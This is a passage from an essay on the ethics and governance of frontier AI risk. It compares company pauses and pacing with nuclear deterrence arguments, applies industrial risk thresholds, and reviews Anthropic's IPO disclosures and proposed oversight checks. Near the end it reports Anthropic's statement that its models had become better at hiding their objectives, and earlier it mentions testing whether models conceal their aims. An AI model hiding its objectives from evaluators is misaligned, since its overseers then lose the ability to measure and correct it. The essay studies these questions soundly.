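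Some people outside the companies also doubt that stopping would help. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and then resume in a worse position, for instance with stronger rivals. He prefers pacing, but complains that no one knows what it means in practice. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried about losing ground, because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. That advantage should matter more as AI does more of the research.

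Amodei's reasons are stronger against one company pausing alone than against a joint pause. An authoritarian state could overtake a company that stopped by itself, but a verified agreement would bind that state as well. In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world would benefit from being able to slow AI development or pause it temporarily, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules. So the two sides disagree more about how soon to use such an option than about whether it should exist, and the timing depends largely on how long safety research will take.

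A pause by one company might still do some good by alarming people. After Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute. But Anthropic could point to specific hacking abilities. A company that stopped over a vaguer fear and resumed three months later with little to show for it might be harder to take seriously next time.

### Measurements that would separate the two views

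Audited records of how companies use computing power would show whether a company had slowed down. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power they use to improve their models, do safety research and serve customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. If the share Anthropic used to improve its models did not fall between November and January, the delay was closer to a schedule change than a slowdown.

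The next model's abilities will also help show whether the delay had a lasting effect. If the model arrives six weeks late but is as capable as the earlier trend predicts for that later date, Anthropic has caught up, as the AI Futures Project expects. If it is only as capable as the trend predicted for the original date, the delay set Anthropic back about six weeks, and short delays are more useful than the simulation implies.

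Amodei's case for pacing depends on modest delays producing large gains in safety. Anthropic could test this by stating before each delay which security weaknesses it means to fix and how much less often the model should misbehave in tests it was not trained on, then letting METR check the results. Steady, large improvements would support him. If several delays brought no progress on the most serious problems, such as telling whether a model is hiding its aims, the case for a long pause would be much stronger.

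The 14-day wait is a good test of Anthropic's effect on its rivals because no law requires it yet. If OpenAI or Google adopted a similar wait soon, they would most likely be imitating Anthropic, especially if they mentioned recruits or customers. To test whether Anthropic also speeds up the race, researchers could record how long rivals take to match a new ability when Anthropic releases it at once and when it holds the model back. If rivals take several months longer when the model is held back, Anthropic's products are speeding up the race, and the safety practices it spreads have to make up for that lost time.

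## Can a nuclear threat be justified by the war it prevents?

AI companies would gladly remove the risk of catastrophe from their products if they knew how. Governments that practise nuclear deterrence would not want to remove it entirely, because they rely on the threat of nuclear retaliation to prevent an attack. They keep weapons that make nuclear war possible in order to make it less likely. They can reduce the risk of accidents, for instance with coded locks on warheads or a hotline to the other side. But if they made their missiles unable to destroy cities, they would lose what they believe protects them.

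### The official case

NATO's 2022 Strategic Concept says the purpose of its nuclear weapons is to preserve peace, prevent coercion and deter aggression, and that NATO will remain a nuclear alliance for as long as nuclear weapons exist. The US government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review says the fundamental role of US nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack on the United States and its allies and partners, and that the country would consider using them only in extreme circumstances. Britain keeps at least one armed submarine at sea at all times, and in 2025 its government promised £15 billion for its warhead programme.

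British governments have also argued for decades that if Britain disarmed alone, no other country would follow. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives reasons to believe this. Russia, North Korea, Pakistan and Israel feel too threatened to consider giving up their nuclear weapons, nobody can force them to, and their leaders expect that disarming alone would destroy them politically.

The claim that other countries would not follow is well supported for complete disarmament. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990, and no other country that had built its own bombs did the same. Partial cuts have been more successful at prompting others to follow. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew most American short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later.

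The philosopher Jeff McMahan points out in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986) that any country with a dangerous neighbour can use the same defence. Fear of the American and Soviet arsenals prompted China to build its own, China's arsenal helped to motivate India to build one, and India's spurred Pakistan. Deterrence may therefore protect each country that adopts it while making the world as a whole more dangerous.

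### Kavka's paradoxes

Suppose that a country can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because its enemy would find out if it were bluffing. Suppose also that retaliating would be wrong, since it would kill millions of innocent people after the threat had already failed. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, draws three odd conclusions from such a case:

1. It can be right to form an intention to do something that it would be wrong to do.
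2. A fully rational and good person cannot form that intention, because he knows he would have conclusive reasons not to act on it.
3. It can therefore be right for a good person to try to make himself worse.

The first contradicts what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that intending to do wrong is itself wrong. The principle is plausible in ordinary life. A man who sets out to murder someone is hardly less guilty if his victim dies of a heart attack first. But Kavka argues that an intention to retaliate is unusual, since it affects what other people do even if nobody ever acts on it. If it deters an attack, it prevents the situation in which the country would do wrong by retaliating.

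A leader who cannot corrupt himself enough to be willing to retaliate could hand control to someone vengeful, or to a machine. In *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence* (1986), the philosopher Douglas Lackey imagines a Retaliation Machine that cuts the chance of a nuclear attack from 90% to 10%. He reasons that if a country may build the machine, it may also switch it on, even though the retaliation considered by itself would be wrong. His example leaves out false alarms, which are the main reason to keep people in charge.

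The philosopher David Gauthier thought that if it is rational to adopt an intention to retaliate, it is also rational to carry it out. David Lewis sides with Kavka in *Devil's Bargains*, but agrees with Gauthier that many cases of deterrence involve no paradox. An enemy may hold back simply because the weapons exist and someone might use them.

In his 1987 book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka argues that a government cannot avoid the problem simply by not deciding what it would do, because a nation can intend to retaliate even if its leaders have not decided to. He thinks a nation intends this if it has the weapons, has plans to use them, and would probably carry out those plans if attacked. Every British prime minister, for example, writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government, and nobody else knows their contents. The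 prime minister could order restraint, but the crews must still be ready to fire.

### Is the intention what makes it wrong?

Many critics argue that nuclear deterrence is wrong because it requires a conditional intention to commit mass murder. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan (1985) opposes nuclear deterrence but rejects this argument. If the ban on such intentions is absolute, then successfully deterring attack for fifty years by threatening retaliation is as wrong as destroying cities, which he finds absurd. If the ban is not absolute, a government can reply that preserving peace justifies the intention.

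He imagines two countries facing the same enemy. Sinceria's leaders firmly intend to retaliate if attacked. Incertia's leaders have scruples and leave the question open, but the enemy senses their doubt and is more likely to attack. Suppose Sinceria has a 1% chance of being attacked and would certainly retaliate, while Incertia has a 10% chance and would retaliate half the time. Incertia is then five times as likely to use its weapons (5% against 1%), yet only Sinceria is in the wrong according to the argument from intentions.

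McMahan thinks the real objection to nuclear deterrence is its risk. In his view, it is wrong, other things being equal, to support a policy that might lead one's government to kill millions of innocent people. This objection is more convincing than those that don't depend on risk, because it explains why a successful threat is less bad than a nuclear war and why a riskier threat is worse than a safer one. It also means that the morality of deterrence depends partly on how likely it is to fail.

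Anthony Kenny disagrees, arguing in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985) that deterrence is immoral because everyone in the chain of command must be willing to take part in a massacre. Lackey observes that on this view the chance of a massacre is irrelevant, because what matters is that each person refuses to be a murderer, even if more people die as a result.

### Choosing between two disasters

If the risk of deterrence matters, a government has to compare it with the risk of disarming. Kavka describes a choice between a smaller chance of nuclear war and a larger chance of domination by a rival, which he considers the lesser disaster. He thinks nobody can estimate these chances well enough to calculate expected losses. When the two disasters are comparably bad, he proposes choosing the course less likely to end in either. He concludes that deterrence is permissible.

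Suppose that over several decades deterrence carries a 5% chance of nuclear war and prevents domination entirely, while disarming carries a 1% chance of nuclear attack and a 20% chance of domination. Under Kavka's rule, the country should keep its weapons, because the total chance of disaster is 5% with them and 21% without them. But disarming lowers the chance of nuclear war by four percentage points and raises the chance of domination by 20, so it has the lower expected loss if nuclear war is more than five times as bad as domination.

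McMahan argues that nuclear war is much worse than domination. Most people would rather live under a foreign dictatorship than die, and anyone who preferred death could still choose it. A large war would also harm neutral countries and might prevent future generations from existing. If he is right, Kavka's rule does not apply, because the two disasters are not comparably bad.

In a 1982 article, which he summarises in *Immoral Risks* (1985), Lackey compared the deaths that could be expected under nuclear deterrence and under American disarmament. He estimated that a nuclear war between two armed superpowers would kill at least 15 times as many people as a nuclear attack on a disarmed America. Deterrence therefore saves lives only if an attack after disarmament would be more than 15 times as likely as war under deterrence. If the chance of war under deterrence were 2%, the chance of attack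 after disarmament would have to be above 30% for deterrence to save lives.

He did not believe the difference was that large, and history gives him some support. The only nuclear attacks so far were on a country without nuclear weapons, but nuclear powers have since accepted defeat or stalemate in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan without using theirs. But none of those countries was a superpower's main rival, so these cases are weak evidence of how safe a disarmed United States would have been. His calculation also counts only lives, which leaves out other harms, including the chance that a rival would use nuclear threats to get its way.

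Kavka's defence compares disarmament with "minimum deterrence", a much more restrained policy than those the superpowers followed. He considered the superpowers' policies far inferior. His argument supports keeping a few submarines, but it does not justify keeping thousands of warheads.

### What the long peace shows

The most popular evidence for deterrence is that no great powers have fought each other directly since 1945, if one leaves out the war between American and Chinese troops in Korea. Nuclear weapons have probably made leaders more cautious. But the memory of two world wars, trade, and American alliances may also have kept the peace. If great-power wars would otherwise have come at random about twice a century, there would still be a one in five chance of 80 years without one.

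A peaceful record is also compatible with a high risk. Two rival powers have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year, they would have had a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one. At nearly 4% a year, the chance would still have been about 5%.

Deterrence can also protect an aggressor. Russia's nuclear weapons are one reason NATO has not sent troops to defend Ukraine. The weapons may prevent a larger war, but they also make it easier for Russia to fight the current one.

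### Near misses

Several times, nuclear war may have depended on one person's judgement. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. By most accounts, the captain wanted to fire it, but another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to consent. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

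Technical failures have caused other scares. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

Weiner (2023) describes two ways to interpret such incidents. The usual interpretation is that deterrence "fails safe", because safeguards work and leaders choose not to launch. The other, which she takes from the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, is that the world was lucky. The outcomes alone do not show which is right. If three incidents each had a one in ten chance of causing a war, there would still be a 73% chance that all three ended peacefully.

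The incidents are better evidence against one version of deterrence theory. Chatham House explains that the balance of terror depended on each side acting rationally and making sure its opponent never had a good reason to attack. But Arkhipov's captain had wrong information, and Petrov's satellites gave a false warning. Even a rational leader can start a war by mistake if he believes one has already begun.

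### Forecasts, and what they imply

In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was about 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. These estimates are open to the same doubts as forecasts of AI catastrophe.

They do help show how large the benefit of deterrence has to be. Suppose the alternative is a world without nuclear weapons, in which a conventional world war would kill 70 million people, roughly as many as the Second World War. The last column shows how far deterrence must lower the chance of such a war by 2045 to prevent more deaths than it causes.

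| Chance of nuclear catastrophe | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Reduction needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 million | 1 million | 1.4 |
| 5% | 100 million | 5 million | 7 |
| 5% | 500 million | 25 million | 36 |
| 5% | 2 billion | 100 million | More than 100, which is impossible |

The death tolls are assumptions, and the largest would be less likely than the forecasters' figures suggest, because those figures cover any catastrophe above 10 million deaths. But they show that deterrence is easy to defend if nuclear war would be limited and very hard to defend if smoke from burning cities would cause a worldwide famine. No single government can choose a world without nuclear weapons, so the table tests the whole system and does not show that one country should disarm alone.

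How long deterrence lasts matters too. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* warns against treating each year as another toss of the same coin. The Cuban crisis frightened both sides, so the chance of war was lower in 1963 than in 1962. The article adds that the annual risk can never reach zero, even if people halve it every year. But the total risk can stay limited without the annual risk reaching zero. If the annual risk started at 1% and halved every decade, the chance of war over all time would be about 14%. At a constant 1% a year, it would reach 14% in 15 years. This makes deterrence much easier to justify as a temporary arrangement than as a permanent one.

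### A permission the Catholic Church withdrew

The Catholic Church once accepted deterrence on roughly that basis. In June 1982 Pope John Paul II told the United Nations that deterrence might still be morally acceptable "as a step on the way toward a progressive disarmament", though not as an end in itself. In 1983 the American bishops gave it a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". They opposed plans to fight and win a long nuclear war, wanted an arsenal that was sufficient rather than superior, and wanted each new weapon judged by whether it would make disarmament more or less likely.

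The bishops' position pleased few philosophers. McMahan noted that they said it was wrong to intend to kill the innocent as part of deterrence, yet declined to call for unilateral disarmament. Three Catholic scholars, John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez, were more consistent. They used just war theory, not pacifism, to argue for giving up nuclear weapons at once. New Oxford Review's *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To* praises their case.

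Pope Francis withdrew the Church's permission for nuclear deterrence. In November 2017 he said that people should firmly condemn both the threat to use nuclear weapons and "their very possession". In Hiroshima two years later he called possessing them immoral.

Unmet conditions explain part of this change. In 2005 the Vatican's representative told a United Nations conference that the Church had never accepted deterrence as permanent, and that deterrence was now driving the development of new weapons and preventing real disarmament. Yet the condition had been partly met, since the number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 15,000 in 2017. The expectation that the nuclear powers would keep disarming until no warheads were left had failed.

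A broken condition explains why the permission ended, but not why Francis went further and condemned possession itself, which is closer to Kenny's view than to the bishops'. He also cited the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons and the danger of accidents, which would have been reasons against them in 1983 as well.

The bishops had set no deadline or numerical test for deciding whether their condition had failed, so the Church took more than three decades to withdraw its acceptance. The condition would be harder to meet today, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, a few months after Trump ordered nuclear testing to resume.

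### What the court left undecided

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In its advisory opinion of July 1996, the court found that using them would generally violate the laws of war. But it could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when its survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part, and the president's casting vote carried it. Three of the judges who voted against it thought nuclear weapons were always unlawful.

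The court also held that if a use of force would be illegal, threatening it is illegal too. This legal rule resembles the principle that Kavka rejected. The exception the court left open is the case that governments rely on most, so the opinion neither approves nor forbids deterrence. The judges all agreed, however, that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and bring those negotiations to a conclusion.

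### Does the reasoning carry over to AI?

Some people defend racing to build powerful AI in similar terms, saying that a country needs it because its rivals will have it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the comparison fails. In its model of a nuclear standoff, striking first is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where I is the cost of acting, D is the damage from nuclear war, and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can reply. If I is 10, D is 1,000 and π is 50%, the prize must exceed 1,020. If the enemy can hide most of its weapons and π falls to 10%, the prize must exceed 9,100. The worse the war would be, the stronger the reason to wait.

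In the model's race to build artificial general intelligence, a country that waits gains no such protection, because its rival's AI could cause the same catastrophe and no threat of retaliation holds the rival back. The expected damage therefore does not affect when a country deploys its own system. This result depends on assuming that waiting does not lower the chance of disaster. If an American delay slows China or makes an agreement more likely, the size of the disaster again becomes a reason to wait.

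Countries could try to create the missing threat. Under a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, each would sabotage any rival project that came close to giving its owner decisive power. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that sabotage would slow both sides down, though probably not halt progress for good, whereas a race speeds them up. Sabotage could also escalate, since a country that failed to stop a project covertly might fire missiles at a nuclear power's data centre.

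The two possible disasters are also less equal than in Kavka's example. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that states would probably rather be conquered by other people than destroyed by AI. When the danger from AI is small, this can make racing more tempting, because losing the race is not the worst result. When the danger is large, a government should accept a greater chance of defeat to reduce it, as McMahan argued about nuclear war.

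Even a complete justification of nuclear deterrence would do little to justify an AI race. A nuclear missile can deter an enemy while sitting in its silo, but a country has to run a powerful AI to get most of its benefits. The missile also can't develop aims of its own, as an AI might. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear arsenal to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them, and argues that the real question is whether humans would still be in control. It also predicts that an AI race would make war over Taiwan more likely.

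### What would count against deterrence

The claim that nuclear weapons kept the peace would be weaker if archives showed that Soviet or American leaders had never seriously wanted a major war, or had held back for reasons unrelated to the weapons. Records of leaders who were ready to attack but stopped because they feared retaliation would strengthen it.

New near misses would weaken the case for nuclear deterrence even if they ended safely, especially if they kept happening after governments had fixed the causes of earlier ones. Better evidence that even a limited nuclear war would cause famine around the world would also weaken it. The case for large arsenals would fail first, because if a few hundred warheads deter a country's enemies as well as thousands do, the extra warheads only add danger.

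A government that claims its rivals would not respond to restraint can test this by making a limited cut that leaves its ability to retaliate intact, as Bush did in 1991, and inviting them to match it. If rivals repeatedly refused or used the opportunity to pull ahead, the official case would be stronger. If they reciprocated and the government still refused to negotiate further cuts, it could no longer blame them for the size of its arsenal.

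## Who may impose the risk, and who should judge it?

An elected government that keeps nuclear weapons at least answers to its voters, though a war could kill people in many other countries. An AI company answers mainly to its founders, investors and customers. Even if the benefits of its work outweigh the risks, people who never agreed to those risks and get little of the benefit can ask what entitles the company to impose them.

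### When a favourable total is not enough

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion once he has fixed the leak. Or the manager can release the gas outdoors, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to fewer expected deaths, 0.9 rather than 10. Hansson argues that a rational manager might still refuse, because sending the repairman would be unfair to him.

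Comparing total gains with total harms also leaves out how the gains are shared. A factory's contribution to Sweden's wealth may outweigh the harm its pollution does to health, but its neighbours suffer all the pollution and get a small share of the wealth. Extinction differs in that it would also kill AI companies' own staff and investors, but the gains from AI are still uneven. Suppose two people face the same 1% chance of death from AI. One who owns shares worth millions and can buy the newest treatments gains much more for that risk than one who lives in a country those treatments will reach 20 years later.

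Hansson starts from a right not to have others expose us to risk, and asks what can override it. Robert Nozick saw no principled place to set a minimum probability below which imposing a risk is allowed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk. People who think that stealing a penny violates someone's rights set no minimum size for a harm, so it is hard to see why they should set a minimum probability.

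Consent does not solve the problem either. If every risk required everyone's consent, any resident could stop others from driving through town or heating a house with coal. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. John Rawls thought they would choose the society whose worst-off members do best, while John Harsanyi thought they would choose the one with the highest expected well-being. Harsanyi's answer leads back to adding up benefits and harms, so imagined consent does not settle the dispute.

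Hansson's own solution is to accept imposing a risk on someone only within a fair system of risk-taking that benefits that person. A stranger's car journey endangers a pedestrian and does her no good, but she benefits from a system that lets her drive too. People can also exchange different risks, as when each of two towns puts up with a factory whose products the other uses. Hansson requires fairness as well as benefit because a system could benefit everyone and still give a lower class all the dangerous work for barely any reward.

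Everyone already belongs to such a system for vaccines and electricity, since people accept the risks of these technologies and live longer because of them. A defender of AI could extend this argument to superintelligence, but only a handful of companies can create that risk, and hardly anyone else can impose a comparable risk in return. The exchange also depends on society surviving long enough for everyone to receive their share. Companies can make the exchange fairer by sharing the gains. Anthropic recently gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, as Mowshowitz notes, but that does not show that anyone agreed to the risk.

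### Can a vote replace consent?

Democracies often accept risks on behalf of people who have not individually agreed to them. Canvey Island, on the Thames, had a cluster of hazardous industrial plants close to homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. The islanders had no veto, but they could question the evidence and vote against the government. In his 1986 report on the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield wrote that public opinion "should underlie the evaluation of risk". He asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, to publish guidelines that the public and Parliament could debate.

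A national vote works less well when the risk is global. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote for superintelligence would leave out nearly everyone it endangered. An international agreement would be better, though giving every country a veto would lead to stalemate. Refusing to build AI also affects people who have not agreed, including patients it might have cured. Neither choice can get everyone's consent, but a public decision by governments that answer to many of the people at risk is easier to defend than a private one.

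Opinion polls give companies little reason to assume public support. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of American adults held this view and only 8% thought development was too slow. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

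These polls do not measure how much risk people would accept for a cure for cancer, and someone can worry about AI and still want it. But builders and the public also disagree about the rewards. In Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, as did 39% of American adults. The staff may well be right, but their expectations make the gamble look better to them than to most of the people who share the risk.

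### What Britain asks of a dangerous factory

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three bands. The regulator generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable whatever the benefits. It considers a yearly risk below about 1 in a million broadly acceptable. In between, people may tolerate a risk for benefits such as jobs or electricity, but the operator must make it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

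The ALARP rule can demand more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because an operator may have to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit. If a better valve would prevent £1 million of expected harm, the operator might have to buy it for £2 million but not for £100 million. This duty matters more in practice than the upper limits, which HSE says "rarely bite". Even in construction, the risk of death in 1999–2000 was about 1 in 21,000.

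The operator of a major hazard also has to convince the regulator, HSE, that the remaining risk is low enough. It writes a safety case, which inspectors assess using HSE's *HID’s approach to ‘as low as reasonably practicable’ (ALARP) decisions* (2025). Since the 1990s, an offshore oil platform has needed HSE to accept its safety case before it can operate. The rule followed the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. The government also took responsibility for offshore safety away from the Department of Energy, which had been promoting oil production at the same time.

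Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* finds that government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a comparable process for AI, in which the developer writes a safety argument and an independent party reviews it. A regulator or the company's board then uses the argument to make a decision, but if the board decides, the company is still judging the safety of its own system.

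### Why limits for individuals do not fit a global catastrophe

Spreading some well-known forecasts of extinction from AI evenly over the years they cover allows a rough comparison with HSE's limits for the public:

| Forecast | Average yearly risk to each person | HSE's band for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster, 2022: 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | Tolerable, if as low as reasonably practicable |
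| Median AI expert, 2022: 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | Unacceptable |
| Hinton's figure for governments: 10% within 20 years | 1 in 190 | Unacceptable |

The superforecasters' figure looks tolerable only because the limit does not depend on how many people would die together. If each of 8.2 billion people faced a separate 1 in 20,000 annual risk, about 410,000 would die every year, and the survivors could investigate and tighten the rules. If everyone shared a single risk of that size, nobody would die from it in most years, but everyone would die if the event occurred. Hansson makes the related point that minimising expected deaths works well for road safety because good and bad luck even out over many accidents. A nuclear war is too large for other outcomes to balance it, even if people made every other decision by the same rule.

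Regulators therefore set separate limits for disasters. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* includes American guidance that a catastrophic aircraft failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. HSE considers the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If the permitted chance fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing 8.2 billion people would be about 1 in 820 billion a year, which is 82 million times stricter than the individual limit.

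HSE does not use its rule in this way. It warns that the rule might not even suit a burst dam, and no safety argument could reliably establish a risk of 1 in 820 billion. But HSE also says society regards some possible consequences as too extreme to accept, however unlikely. A project that exceeds the individual limits is therefore too dangerous, but meeting them is not enough to show that a project is safe enough.

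*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that AI companies state how much risk is too much. Because the risks are so hard to estimate, it recommends using those limits mainly to decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards. Stating a limit would be clearer than calling a risk "low", but it leaves open who should set the limit.

### The trouble with judging one's own case

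The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people do harm without feeling guilty, which he called moral disengagement. He described eight ways they do it: citing a worthy purpose, using bland language, comparing themselves with someone worse, saying they were following orders, sharing the responsibility with a group, playing down the harm, dehumanising the victims and blaming them. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, students who thought they were giving other people electric shocks chose stronger shocks when the whole group was responsible for the level.

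Several of these resemble the reasons institutions give for continuing dangerous work. Curing disease is a worthy purpose, "imperfect alignment" is bland language, and a company that calls itself safer than its rivals is comparing itself with someone worse. If others would build the technology anyway, no single company seems responsible.

But reasons of this kind can also be true. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life has a worthy purpose, and Bandura's list does not distinguish her from a torturer who claims to have one. His work shows a general tendency, so it cannot establish what happened inside Anthropic or the Pentagon. AI executives also fit his account poorly, because many of them emphasise the danger. To show moral disengagement at a particular institution, a critic would need evidence such as records of staff finding a new justification each time an old one failed.

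Letting institutions judge their own risks is dangerous even when nobody is biased. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described one reason, the unilateralist's curse, in a 2016 paper. Suppose that a project is too dangerous, and that each of five honest laboratories independently has a 20% chance of mistakenly thinking it safe. If any of them can go ahead alone, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. If three of the five had to agree, the chance of the project going ahead would be about 6%.

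### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its first public share offering on 26 October 2026. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that 93 of its 335 pages are about risks. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it went public.

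Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company acknowledged that its own people shared this concern. The company also wrote that its models had become better at hiding their objectives, so it might become less able to measure their alignment. An AI catastrophe might cause more damage than the entire insurance industry could cover.

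Anthropic presented most of these dangers as threats to its business. For example, it warned that if its models advanced too fast for its safety measures, accidents, regulation or a damaged reputation "could adversely affect our business". Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. On his reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it told investors that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that this process must be pursued "very carefully, if at all".

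Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects that Anthropic's IPO prospectus covers the risks AI poses to its shareholders but not the risks its products pose to everyone else. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". He points out that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests with the public's. He and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 risks from AI, including some that the prospectus leaves out, such as workers losing skills by relying too much on AI.

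The omission is not surprising, because a prospectus is meant to warn investors. But the warning about insurance shows why the public needs its own document. Shareholders can lose only what they invested. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage and had no insurance, other people would bear at least $4 trillion of it. Investors could therefore profit from a gamble that is bad for the world as a whole, as long as the potential catastrophe falls short of extinction.

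Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, had made a broader criticism in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but thinks Amodei's commercial ambitions come first: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf adds that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

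None of this shows that Amodei's arguments are wrong. A drug company that profits from a medicine may be right that it works, and regulators find out by examining the trials. Motives matter more when outsiders cannot examine the evidence, which is often the case with Anthropic. Amodei has answered such criticism by listing safety decisions that cost the company money, including strict filters against biological weapons and support for California's AI safety law. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, though he thinks other considerations forced some of the decisions. The list is good evidence that Amodei is sincere, but he could still be misjudging the risk.

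### Who could stop a project?

Amodei compares the METR evaluators embedded at Anthropic to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that power behind them to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also expects badly paid evaluators to eventually apply for jobs at the company they are evaluating.

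Amodei has asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, so Karpf is too harsh in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. METR has also shown independence by publicly criticising Anthropic's evidence. But its evaluators can only report what they find, and Anthropic can withdraw their access unless a law requires it.

The outside auditors promised under the White House accord have a similar weakness. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month. The accord is voluntary, and the companies will choose their own auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against.

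Members of Congress have made three stronger proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The table shows how the proposals differ from the checks companies have accepted voluntarily.

| Check | Status in early December 2026 | Power to stop a project |
|---|---|---|
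| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | In place | Indirect, because it helps choose the board; founders and employees together can overrule it |
| Embedded evaluators | In place at Anthropic | None; they can report problems |
| Outside auditors | Promised by 31 December | None under the voluntary accord |
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Proposed | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
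| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Proposed | An advanced model would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow; most measures would take 18 months to start |

Only the proposed laws would let an outsider stop a project against a company's wishes, and President Trump would probably have to sign them. Approval before release would also come too late for some dangers, because a company can use a powerful model in its own research long before selling it. The limits on growth in the SAFE AI Act are the most promising answer to that problem, if they take effect in time.

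A government can have its own reasons to want a dangerous technology. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. Nolan reports that the Department of War also named the company a security risk, and that the dispute is still in court. A regulator that answered to the same president might find it hard to block a model the military wanted. The Commerce Department exists partly to promote American business, so it is a poor place for a safety regulator, as Britain's Department of Energy was before Piper Alpha. An independent agency could refuse more easily, but it could not stop a project in China.
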